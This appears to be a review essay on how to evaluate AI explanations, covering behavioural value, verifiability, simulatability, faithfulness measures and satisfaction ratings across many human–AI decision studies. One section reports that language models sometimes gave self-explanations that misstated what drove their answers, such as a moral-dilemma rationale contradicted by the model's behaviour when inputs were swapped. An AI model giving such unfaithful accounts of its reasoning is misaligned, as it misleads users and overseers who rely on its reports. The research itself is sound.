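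So when people decide better with a heatmap, they can't have been using all the information in the X-ray before. Guo and colleagues describe several ways people fail to use it fully. Some in effect see a blurred version of the features, like a doctor who overlooks a faint shadow. Others judge the probabilities correctly but choose erratically because they lack time. An explanation can help both groups, but it can do little for someone who knows nothing about how the features or the predictions relate to the disease, unless it gives the probability directly.

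The proof is sound, but its premises are strong. The first premise fails if the explanation includes information from outside the case, such as a record that a language model has looked up. It also fails if the question is about the model and the explanation draws on the model's internal activity, because two models can give the same output for the same input while working differently inside. The framework's test on a language model trained on toxic comments is such a case.

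The second premise fails for most people affected by a decision. A refused loan applicant may not know what was in the file the lender's model used, so a letter that reveals a wrongly recorded missed payment gives them new information. People can also know things that the file leaves out, and then the calculated ceiling is too low. The framework includes a test for this.

No real person satisfies the third premise. For example, an explanation might show a trainee two similar past patients and their diagnoses. The ideal decider already knows how often such patients are ill, while the trainee is still learning it. "Helping people with limited abilities" therefore includes teaching them as well as catching their lapses of attention. These need different experiments, because teaching should still have an effect after the explanation is gone.

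### Random highlights on hotel reviews

Guo and colleagues then reanalysed two published experiments. In the first, from *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018), participants read hotel reviews and judged whether each was genuine or written to deceive. Without help they were right 51.1% of the time, while a simple word-based model reached 87%. Seeing the model's prediction raised people's accuracy to 61.9%. Adding two similar reviews as examples raised it to 69.7%, and adding a heatmap of the ten words with the most weight in the model raised it to 72.5%. Another group saw a heatmap of ten words picked at random.

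In the second experiment, Bansal and colleagues asked people to judge whether reviews of books and beers were positive or negative. Participants saw the model's prediction and confidence, with or without highlighted words. There were four kinds of highlights: those from experts, those marking evidence for the model's preferred answer, those marking evidence for both answers, and those that switched between the last two formats depending on the case.

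| Task | Explanation | Behavioural value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive reviews | Heatmap | 0.10 | 0.07 to 0.13 |
| | Similar examples | 0.08 | 0.04 to 0.11 |
| | Random heatmap | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.10 |
| Book sentiment | Preferred answer | 0.01 | 0.00 to 0.02 |
| | Both answers | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.01 |
| | Adaptive | 0.01 | 0.00 to 0.02 |
| | Expert | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.01 |
| Beer sentiment | Preferred answer | −0.01 | −0.02 to 0.00 |
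| | Both answers | −0.02 | −0.03 to −0.01 |
| | Adaptive | −0.01 | −0.02 to 0.00 |
| | Expert | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.01 |

The random heatmap had no connection to the model's reasons, yet it produced about 70% of the real heatmap's gain, and the two intervals overlap. Both heatmaps may have helped mainly by getting participants to agree with a good model more often. In Lai and Tan's study, participants agreed with the model on 78.7% of reviews when they saw the real heatmap and 73.4% when they saw the random one. Someone who accepted 78.7% of an 87%-accurate model's verdicts at random would be right about 71% of the time (0.787 × 0.87 + 0.213 × 0.13). Participants with the real heatmap were right 72.5% of the time, so telling the model's good verdicts from its bad ones may account for only a point or two of their accuracy.

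This is the same problem as in the photocopier example, except that the outcome is accuracy rather than compliance. If the model had been right on only 45% of the reviews, the same rate of agreement would have lowered people's accuracy to about 47%, below what they managed alone. A positive behavioural value shows that displaying the explanation helped in that setting. To show that its content helped, an experiment needs a control group that gets something of the same form with the content removed, and few experiments have one.

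For the sentiment task, Guo and colleagues found that the explanations contained almost no information missing from people's own decisions, and they say their framework would have predicted the null result. I would be cautious about treating that as a successful prediction, because under their own theory an explanation with little information of its own can still help people use the features. They also warn that ranking explanations by information may not match ranking them by effect.

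Another technical difficulty is that every review is unique, so an ideal decider fitted to past reviews would memorise the answers. Guo and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar reviews and treating each group as one signal. Their appendix says that participants should then see the grouped signals as well, because otherwise the ideal score is no longer a guaranteed upper limit. But in Lai and Tan's study, years earlier, participants had read the full reviews.

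### What larger bodies of evidence show

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analysed 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers. People with AI help did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the person or the AI system alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39). Whether the AI system gave explanations made no significant difference to either result. Guo and colleagues cite this meta-analysis as showing that explanations did not significantly improve decisions, but they mistakenly describe the 370 effect sizes as 370 studies.

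That finding is weaker evidence about explanations than it seems, because it comes from comparing experiments that had explanations with experiments that didn't, and these also differed in tasks, participants and models. A randomised comparison within one experiment, which behavioural value requires, is a better test.

The relative skill of the person and the model mattered much more. Combinations outperformed both the person and the AI system when people alone were better than the system, but did worse than the system alone when it was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same set-up for different tasks. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI system 73% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds in photographs, people alone scored 81%, the AI system 73% and the two together 90%, presumably because people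 who know birds can tell when the system is wrong.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers and found that participants mostly had no chance to learn. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. With explanations but no feedback, human–AI combinations did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.31 standard deviations. With both, they did better by 0.30, although the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. Only 24 effect sizes had both, and no study had assigned feedback at random, so this result needs further testing. It fits the third premise above. Without feedback, people can't find out how an explanation relates to the right answer, and it is unclear how they are supposed to use it.

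Recent trials mostly find little benefit over the AI system's answer alone:

- In one experiment described by *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% with a saliency map as well. The last step was not statistically significant.
- In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people solving visual puzzles saw the AI system's answer first and its explanation afterwards. When the answer was wrong, their accuracy stayed at 33.7%. When it was right, accuracy slipped from 64.8% to 62.0%, a change that could be due to chance.
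- In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), about as many participants outperformed the AI system with a neutral explanation as with its prediction alone. Fewer did so when the explanation was written to persuade.

A trial with 101 American radiologists looks more encouraging. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave each radiologist 20 cases, with either no AI help or one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. Radiologists who got step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who got a plain diagnosis (95% interval 0.3 to 14.2), and 9.7 points more accurate than those who got a list of five possible diagnoses.

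But asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also improved its diagnoses, from 75% correct to 80%. The advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for this. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases where all three outputs were right or all were wrong, the effect was no longer significant, though this also excluded the cases where AI help was most likely to matter. They think the reasoning helped doctors spot errors. It may have done so compared with the five-item list, but there is little sign that it did compared with a plain diagnosis. When the diagnosis and its explanation were both wrong, 30.4% of doctors' answers followed the step-by-step version and 30.6% followed the plain one. GPT-4 alone also did better than every group of radiologists.

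*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports larger gains from training explanations for their effect on people. Participants judged whether texts were written by people or by AI. They were right 50.2% of the time with the text alone, 63.8% with explanations trained on records of human decisions, and between 51.2% and 55.2% with five other types of explanation. When the explanations were trained on a language model's decisions instead, participants were right only 55.2% of the time. This may be because language models use explanations differently from people. Given the untrained explanations, a language model playing the participant was right 76.4% of the time, while people stayed near chance. The result supports the doubts about using language models as stand-ins for human readers.

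Even when explanations improve decisions, another way of using the same AI system may improve them more. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compared explained advice with a procedure that collects human and AI judgements independently and then combines them. The procedure was more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons. For expert dermatologists, explanations added nothing to plain advice, while the procedure added three percentage points. The procedure did worse on Lai and Tan's hotel reviews, where the accuracy of the human judgements was close to chance.

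### Can people check the answer?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps someone decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI system's answer. The paper offers this as a theory of why most explanations fail.

Their main example is a maze. The system says whether there is a way through, and explains a "yes" by drawing the path. Finding a path is slow but tracing one is quick, so a person can accept the correct answers and spend their effort on the rest. This works even if the system is less accurate than the person. However, the drawing can only confirm a "yes", because a path that runs into a wall doesn't prove that no other path exists. The drawing also isn't enough if the system is asked which of three exits is nearest and draws only the path to that one, because the person still has to measure the other two.

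The task matters more than the type of explanation. Highlighting a sentence in an encyclopedia can settle where Einstein was born, but highlighting the praise in a film review can't settle whether the review is positive, since the reviewer may turn against the film at the end. For other questions, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend, nobody can verify the answer at the time. Fok and Weld also think faithfulness hardly matters for a single decision, for the same reason it hardly mattered to the doctor who could check a language model's evidence.

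Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies. In all five where the explanation let the person verify the AI system's answer, the person and the AI system together did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three the AI system's answer and confidence score had the same effect without an explanation. However, Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known, and the five successes involved mazes and question answering, so something else about those tasks could be responsible.

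Being able to verify a system's answers also isn't enough for good decisions. Fok and Weld imagine two people sorting images into a thousand categories with a system that is right 10% of the time. Both can always tell whether it is right. With its help, one improves from 80% accuracy to 82%, and the other from 50% to 55%. They rely on the system equally well, but their results are far apart because they must still classify the other 90% of images themselves. Fok and Weld take this as a reason to measure performance as well as reliance.

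Guo and colleagues reject the theory because, in their view, it assumes that an explanation has to reveal the state directly and ignores how explanations, predictions and features go together. The biopsy example supports them in principle. A heatmap that points to the sign can't verify that the patient is ill, since 15% of patients with the sign are healthy, but it raises the doctor's score from 0.545 to 0.602.

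Part of the disagreement comes from different standards of success. Fok and Weld want a person and a model together to do better than either alone, so they count Lai and Tan's heatmaps as a failure (72.5% against the model's 87%). Guo and colleagues count the same heatmaps as a gain of 0.10 because they compare people with and without the explanation. Fok and Weld also say that verification comes in degrees. If a hint that makes the answer somewhat more or less likely counts as a little verification, the biopsy heatmap fits their theory, but then the theory amounts to little more than the claim that explanations help when they help people judge the answer.

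The evidence favours Fok and Weld, because the reanalysed experiments contain no clear case of an unverifiable explanation helping through its content. The sentiment explanations had no effect, and a random heatmap reproduced most of the gain on hotel reviews. Guo and colleagues have shown that such a case is possible, but finding one would take an experiment with a content-free control.

### Testing explanations on their intended use

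Both sides agree that usefulness should be tested on a specific task. *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) describes a procedure in which researchers first define a concrete use with people who know the field. They then choose explanations, along with alternatives that aren't explanations, and compare them, starting with inexpensive tests and ending with real users.

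They report two applications. In the first, fraud analysts at the company Feedzai reviewed real past transactions, and none of three popular explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, improved their decisions over the model's score alone. In the second, a simplified version of matching papers to peer reviewers, most participants who saw highlights from standard methods thought the highlights were helpful but made significantly worse decisions. A tool built for the task did better than both the score alone and the standard explanations. It highlighted similar passages in the two documents, and so explained nothing about the model. Without that tool in the comparison, the researchers might have concluded that highlighting was a bad idea.

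Analysts' time is expensive, so Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) developed a cheaper first round of testing in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*. They train a program on the right answers and the same information that participants would see, including the explanation. If the program can't learn to answer new questions from an explanation, people probably can't either.

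They tried this on several tasks and, for two of them, ran studies with 20 online participants per group. The first of these tasks was to judge whether a model's output would go up if a certain input went up. The second was to judge whether the model's training data had a fault in which the average age had replaced the true age of some high earners. GAM in the table is a kind of model simple enough for people to read its workings directly.

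| Explanation | Raising an input: program | Raising an input: people | Data fault: program | Data fault: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% | 100% | 67.4% |
| GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% | 100% | 64.4% |
| None | 60.3% | 48.6% | 67.3% | 40.7% |

LIME was the best choice for one task and a poor one for the other, so it makes little sense to ask whether LIME or SHAP is more useful in general. LIME was best for the task about slopes because its scores are slopes. A SHAP score instead compares the case with the average one, so a positive score for income may only mean that the applicant's income is already favourable.

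The program's jump from 60.3% to 99.7% is consistent with the proof that explanations add nothing for an ideal reasoner, because the cases came from many different models. The explanation showed how each model would respond to a change, which was information that the features and the prediction didn't contain.

People scored far below the program throughout. The program has no biases and doesn't get tired or misread a chart, so Chen and colleagues say that its accuracy shouldn't be used to predict how accurate people will be. They recommend acting only on large differences between explanations. Used this way, the method can save a researcher from testing an explanation that doesn't contain the answer.

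Guo and colleagues object that this test could also reject explanations that would have worked. For example, a note that the model is often wrong is the same for every case, so it doesn't help the program judge any particular one, but a person might respond by relying more on what they can see for themselves. However, when Lai and Tan falsely told participants that the model was about 50% accurate, those participants followed it more than participants who had heard nothing about its accuracy. The effect largely disappeared when the message added that this meant being correct 5 times out of 10.

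## Substitute measures: prediction, faithfulness and user ratings

Most studies measure something easier than the quality of people's decisions. They score how accurately the explanation reflects the model, how well people can predict the model after reading it, or how highly people rate it.

Faithfulness scores are evidence of usefulness only if people understand a model better when its explanations are more faithful, and make better decisions when they understand the model better. Either assumption can be wrong. An applicant who receives the explanation "missed payments −0.125, debt −0.075" may not know how to read it. Another may understand it but be unable to do anything about payments they have already missed.

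Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, hypothesised a similar chain, in which good, satisfying explanations help users form a good mental model (their own picture of how the system works), and this model leads to appropriate trust and better performance. The updated version, *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), concedes that the chain is deficient as a psychological theory but still uses it to decide what to measure. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness as complementary dimensions of quality.

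### Predicting what the model will do

Simulatability is how well an explanation lets an observer predict what the model will output. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two ways to test it. In forward simulation, the observer sees an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the observer sees an input, the model's output and the explanation, and predicts the output for an altered input. In a forward test of the loan model, the observer would see a new application with its attribution scores and predict whether the lender approved it. In a counterfactual test, the observer would see a refusal explained by two missed payments and predict what would have happened with only one.

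The observer's accuracy with an explanation doesn't show how much the explanation helped. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), people who saw saliency maps predicted an image classifier's output correctly only 60.7% of the time, even though the maps helped. Researchers therefore often report the simulatability gain, which is the observer's accuracy with the explanation minus their accuracy without it. The gain has the same form as the behavioural value of an explanation, but it counts correct predictions of the model instead of good decisions.

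A gain of nine points is harder to achieve when the observer is already right most of the time. Normalized simulatability gain (NSG) adjusts for this by dividing the gain by the largest gain possible:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.79, the NSG is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30, so the explanation has removed 30% of the errors. A rise from 0.90 to 0.93 gives the same result. An explanation that leads to perfect predictions has an NSG of 1, and one that makes predictions worse has a negative NSG. The measure becomes unstable when the observer is almost always right without the explanation. If an observer gets 98 of 100 questions right without it and 99 with it, a difference of one answer produces an NSG of 0.5.

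Some people need an explanation only to predict what a system will do. A driver deciding when to take over from a self-driving car needs to know what the car will do next, and simulatability directly measures how well people can predict this. For a doctor deciding on a biopsy, simulatability is a substitute measure, because the doctor has little reason to care what the model would have said about a slightly different patient unless that helps with the current one.

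### Language models explaining themselves

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent test of this kind in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They asked 18 language models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, to answer two-option questions and explain their answers. The questions came from seven datasets and included whether a patient has heart disease and whether an employee will soon quit. Five other language models then predicted each model's answer to a similar question, once without the explanation and once with it. The two questions in each of the 7,000 pairs differed in at most two features, and both came from the original data, so the cases were realistic.

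The explanations improved prediction for all 18 models. Accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which corresponds to an NSG of 11% to 37%. NSG also varied widely by subject, from 42.8% for diabetes to 6.0% for moral dilemmas about a car that must hit one of two groups. No explanation could have reached 100%, because the models don't always give the same answer to the same question. Mayne and colleagues estimated the highest achievable NSG for two models by asking them every question repeatedly. The estimate was 77.8% for Qwen3-32B, which scored 35.6%, and 91.0% for Gemma-3-27B, which scored 34.9%.

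Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, driving straight on would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to drive straight on, explaining that since the numbers were equal, it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". A reader who believed this would have predicted that it would also drive straight on when the researchers swapped the genders, but it swerved and hit the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

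Most of the misleading explanations don't fit the pattern of models hiding social biases. In questions about people's incomes, explanations were more likely to be highly misleading when the altered question changed the person's education or occupation, but not when it changed their sex, race or age. Mayne and colleagues think the models mostly have trouble putting their criteria into words.

The study also tested whether it matters which model writes the explanation. It replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The table shows the NSG for the top three models in each family.

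| Model family | Own explanation | Outsider's explanation | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

The models' own explanations did better than explanations from other models in every family. Mayne and colleagues attribute this to privileged access, which other researchers dispute. But explanations from other models achieved between 88% and 95% of the gain, even though those models couldn't see what had happened inside the model they were explaining. Much of what helps the predictors is apparently what any capable model would say in support of that answer. One model may still describe another's reasons fairly accurately, since two models that have learned from similar text may well give cholesterol a similar weight.

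Mayne and colleagues define a faithful explanation as one that helps an observer predict the model on related inputs. By that measure, an outsider's explanation is almost as faithful as the model's own, which complicates the paper's title. If faithfulness instead means reflecting what drove the output, NSG is at best indirect evidence of it. NSG is easier to interpret as a measure of how much predictive information an explanation contains.

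The gains may also depend on the tidy format of the questions. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) looked at unusual behaviour and mistakes in response to open-ended prompts. Explanations from two untrained models did not help the predictors. After training, the models' explanations helped weak predictors but hurt strong ones, because the trained models made confident, specific statements about what would have changed their behaviour, and these were often wrong.

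### People and AI systems as observers

All the predictors in those two experiments were language models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, used both people and language models. They took GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no general knowledge questions and asked 28 volunteers to predict its answers to follow-up questions, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it.

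Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, an NSG of about 5%. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. No group answered twice without an explanation, so part of the accuracy gain may come from seeing the question a second time.

The AI judges seemed to benefit far more than people did. Averaged over explanations from three models, accuracy rose by about 30 points for the weaker judge and 15 for the stronger one. Some of this gain may reflect a difference in the task, because the AI judges could decide that the material didn't allow a prediction. An explanation could therefore raise their score by making them guess more often. On the questions that people also answered, an AI judge agreed with them about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A study with only AI judges would have given a very different impression of how much these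 explanations help people.

The volunteers' notes suggest when an explanation helps. One volunteer read that programmes such as the National School Lunch Program give free or cheap lunches to eligible students, and used this to predict how GPT-4 would answer a follow-up question about whether schools guarantee lunch. That explanation stated a criterion that also applied to the follow-up. Another volunteer read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth cite this explanation as one that persuades without indicating what the model will do.

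The choice of follow-up questions also affected the score. People gained six points on questions that added background facts and lost two on questions written by GPT-3.5. With 100 answers of each type, these differences amount to a few answers, but the AI judges' gains also varied with the type of question.

### Shortcuts in automated tests

A language model can score well as an observer without using the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues demonstrated this in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) with models that sort texts into categories, such as by assigning an occupation to a short biography. In their tests, the observer studies some texts, the labels the model gave them and explanations of those labels. It then predicts the model's labels for new texts, without explanations.

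The obvious shortcut is to read the new text and give its true label. The researchers limited this strategy to a score of 50% by choosing test texts so that the first model had mislabelled half of them. Yet on several datasets, language models told only the task and the category names scored above 70%. They must have made the same mistake as the first model on at least 40% of the texts it got wrong, presumably because those texts would mislead many readers.

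Explanations did little to improve the observer's predictions. Two explanation methods both averaged 0.712 on a set of biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, even though one method's explanations looked far more informative. For the label "dentist", it listed terms such as "Dentistry" and "teeth" as evidence in favour, while the other listed "Professor" and "Faculty" as evidence against. Explanations helped most on texts where the labels were hard to tell apart, such as "anger" and "annoyance". Telling the observer to imitate the model, rather than just label the text, generally made its predictions worse.

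As a remedy, researchers had already proposed replacing the category names with "Class_0", "Class_1" and so on, so that the observer has to work out what each class means from the examples and explanations. Poché and colleagues tested this with a deliberately useless explanation that gives only the original name of the class, such as "surgeon" for Class_0. It ranked above every real method of the same type. The explanation contains nothing about how the model recognises surgeons, but once the observer knows which class is which, the observer can go back to labelling the texts itself.

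Hiding the names more carefully wouldn't solve the problem, because synonyms also reveal them. The list with "Dentistry" and "teeth" reveals the label almost as plainly as the word "dentist", so a real method could also rank highly because its explanations reveal the label. Poché and colleagues recommend including the useless explanation in every such comparison as a check. They also recommend using several different observers, more of the model's errors, and tasks that the observers can't already do.

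Their observers were fairly small language models that did not reason before answering, and larger ones might make better use of explanations. The experiment by Mayne and colleagues also avoids part of the problem. Its predictors saw the real answer options and the model's original answer in both conditions, so an explanation couldn't raise the score merely by revealing what a label meant. A predictor that solved the task itself would be more accurate both with and without the explanation, so the measured gain would change little.

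### More faithful explanations and human understanding

Computing faithfulness scores takes even fewer resources than using AI observers. The scores' value for users depends on whether more faithful explanations help people understand a model better. To test this, Baer and colleagues varied the faithfulness of explanations and asked 200 people to predict an AI system's decisions.

Each participant saw a jagged line with a heatmap over it and predicted whether the AI would label it Class A or Class B. The label depended on one short stretch of the line, where a peak meant A and a valley meant B. The rest of the line had random peaks and valleys of similar size, so the relevant stretch was hard to find without the heatmap. The heatmap showed where to look but not which class was right. There was no real AI system; the researchers set the labels by this rule, so they knew exactly what a faithful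 explanation would highlight.

They then made the heatmap less faithful by sliding the highlighted region sideways, so that it covered only 85%, 70% or 55% of the relevant stretch. Each participant saw only one level of faithfulness. Participants practised on 20 lines, seeing the AI's label after each, and then predicted its label for 20 more without feedback. Guessing would give an accuracy of .500.

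| Faithfulness | Participants | Mean prediction accuracy | Could name the rule afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | .690 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | .625 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | .544 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | .525 | 2 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%, and lower at 70% than at 85%. Going from 70% to 55% made no detectable difference, and the researchers could rule out a drop of ten percentage points or more. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, with an estimated drop of 6.6 points and a 95% interval from a drop of 14.8 to a rise of 1.7. Rival explanation methods may differ by about as much as these two levels, so their developers can't tell from this experiment whether users would notice the difference.

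Lower faithfulness reduced the averages mainly by reducing the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI, which the averages alone don't show. With fully faithful heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 16 of the 20 labels correctly, while many others did little better than chance. At 70% and 55% faithfulness, nobody got more than 15 right.

Of the 23 people who best predicted the AI's output with fully faithful heatmaps, only 12 could name the rule. Nine described something else, such as the overall trend of the line, and two reported no pattern. These 11 may have learned to associate a shape under the highlight with a label without realising that this was the AI's rule, or they may have understood the rule but failed to put it into words, since an abstract curve is hard to describe in a sentence or two. The experiment can't show which. Either way, people who predict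 an AI's output well can't always say what it is doing, which they might need to do in a complaint or a bug report.

The study's design limits what it shows about real systems. Every group had a heatmap, so we can't tell whether the less faithful ones were just uninformative or drew people's attention away from the right place. The simulated AI was also always right, so a faithful heatmap showed what mattered for the task. This would not be true of the model that relied on a hospital's name. Baer and colleagues suggest varying the AI's accuracy and the explanation's faithfulness separately.

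### Earlier studies with images

Several earlier studies had compared faithfulness scores with human performance and mostly found no relationship. Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked people to identify objects and dog breeds in photographs with the help of an AI system. Attribution maps were no more effective than showing people the most similar training images. On the harder task, telling dog breeds apart, people with attribution maps did worse than the AI alone. The maps' automatic scores correlated poorly with how well people and the AI did together.

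*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) used forward simulation with 1,150 participants. How much a given attribution method helped varied widely between three realistic scenarios. In their review of these studies, Baer and colleagues note that faithfulness scores had no clear link with people's predictions. On some datasets, people understood less with the more faithful explanations, possibly because these were more complicated. In another study they reviewed, Kares and colleagues compared three saliency methods using ratings, prediction tasks and computed scores, and found that the best method depended on which kind of measure they used.

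Faithfulness may still matter despite these results. The methods also differed in appearance and complexity, and the differences in their scores were often small. People can also recognise a dog without a heatmap, so a poor explanation need not lower their score. The effect was easier to see when Morrison and colleagues deliberately gave people incorrect explanations, which made them worse at classifying birds, especially if they were non-experts.

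The jagged lines removed these complications, and there faithfulness had a substantial effect. Together, the studies suggest that seriously unfaithful explanations hurt people who have no other information to rely on, but they give little reason to prefer one method to another just because it scores a few points higher on faithfulness.

### Predicting the AI and making the decision

An explanation that helps people predict a model's output may still not help them make decisions, because a prediction task forces them to study the explanation, whereas someone making a decision can ignore it. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared the two situations in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, using the same AI system and almost the same explanations.

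Participants saw photographs of 24 plates of food. The question was whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI answered correctly 75% of the time and explained its answers by either showing four plates it had identified as similar or listing the main ingredients it had recognised. In the prediction experiment, 183 people saw the true fat content and guessed the AI's answer. In the decision experiment, 102 people answered the question themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendation with explanations, 19 saw only the recommendation, and 18 had no help. Everyone who saw explanations got both types, one in each half of the session.

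| | Similar plates | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI** | | |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Preferred this AI | 62% | 38% |
| **Making the decision** | | |
| Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Preferred this AI | 37% | 63% |

People who had to predict the AI's answer preferred to see similar plates. People who had to make the decision themselves preferred the ingredient list, although they caught more of the AI's mistakes with the similar plates. In one case the AI had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, which was easy to spot when the four "similar" plates contained fries. The prediction task showed no difference in accuracy between the two explanations. A designer who instead relied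 on the preferences of the people making decisions would have chosen the ingredient list, which left more errors uncorrected.

Buçinca and colleagues think mental effort explains the reversal. People in the prediction experiment found the ingredient list more demanding. When making their own decisions, they could avoid that effort by accepting the recommendation. A follow-up study with eleven people fits this account. They made the decisions while thinking aloud, which presumably made them pay more attention, and eight of them preferred the similar plates, like the people in the prediction experiment. But the follow-up participants were mostly graduate students, which could also explain the difference.

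The evidence against prediction tasks is weaker than that against ratings. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two explanations in either experiment, so the prediction task's result was correct on that measure. It missed only the difference on the AI's mistakes, though a human check matters most in those cases. The prediction task also seems to have worked poorly as a test of understanding, because participants matched the AI's answer only 64% of the time, when they could have matched it 75% of the time by repeating the true answer shown on the screen.

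Explanations did help the deciders, who were right 46% of the time alone, 68% with recommendations and 74% with explanations as well. The evidence for the last gain comes from a comparison with only 19 people, and the analysis appears to have counted each of their answers as an independent observation, which makes the result look more certain than it is. However, Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same design and got the same main results.

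Baer and colleagues accept that success in a prediction task doesn't guarantee better decisions, but they defend it as a minimum requirement. They argue that an explanation that can't help people predict a simple system under controlled conditions is unlikely to help them in practice. This is reasonable when people need to understand the model, as an engineer does, but less convincing when they can check the answer directly. For example, a path drawn through a maze helps someone decide whether to accept the system's answer, even if they still can't predict how the system will handle the next maze.

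### Asking people whether they are satisfied

The Explanation Satisfaction Scale is one of the most widely used questionnaires in XAI research. Hoffman and colleagues designed it to measure how far users feel that they understand an AI system after an explanation. The 2023 version has seven statements, which people rate from 1 to 5. They cover whether the explanation

- tells the user how the system works
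- is satisfying
- has enough detail
- seems complete
- tells the user how to use the system
- is useful for the user's goals
- shows how accurate the system is

The definition is about a feeling, and *Measures for explainable AI* warns that people may feel satisfied even when their understanding is fragmentary or wrong. It also cites research showing that people often overestimate how well they understand complex systems, and that asking them to explain a system in their own words can correct this.

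Hoffman and colleagues tested the scale in two ways. Thirty-five people at a meeting of XAI researchers judged whether each statement was essential or useful for measuring satisfaction, and mostly agreed that it was. Then eight volunteers used the scale to rate good and bad explanations of things like cruise control and hurricane forecasts. The bad explanations were sparse and partly false. Good explanations averaged 42.75 points and bad ones 30.00, but with so few people the difference was not statistically significant. The volunteers presumably used a different version of the scale from the one published in 2018, which had eight statements and a maximum of 40 points.

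They concluded that the scale was valid. Baer and colleagues say that it has never had a proper psychometric validation, and the evidence supports this claim. Even if the scale reliably separates good explanations from sparse and partly false ones, that does not show that satisfied users understand a model.

In the experiment with the jagged lines, participants rated five statements adapted from the scale. The ratings correlated strongly with one another (between .65 and .83) but weakly with prediction accuracy (.24 at most). Of those who saw fully faithful heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. So did 40% of those who saw heatmaps at 70% faithfulness and 37% of those who saw them at 55%, although both groups' predictions were close to chance.

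Other experiments also show that user ratings can differ greatly from the facts. Buçinca and colleagues cite a study by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times more when misleading explanations hid its bias than when truthful ones revealed it. This study is more direct evidence about AI than the photocopier experiment.

Developers can also make an explanation more convincing without making it more faithful. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), language models explained their decisions by making edits to a text that were meant to change their own answer. One style of prompt produced edits that were smaller and closer to the evidence people would have picked, but less likely to change the model's answer. People rating the edits by eye would probably have preferred that prompt, even though its explanations were less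 faithful.

Ratings may still help predict whether people will keep reading an explanation. If they dislike it, they may stop, and then its content can't help them. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that trust and preference may predict whether people intend to pay attention to a system, and they recommend collecting ratings alongside measures of performance.

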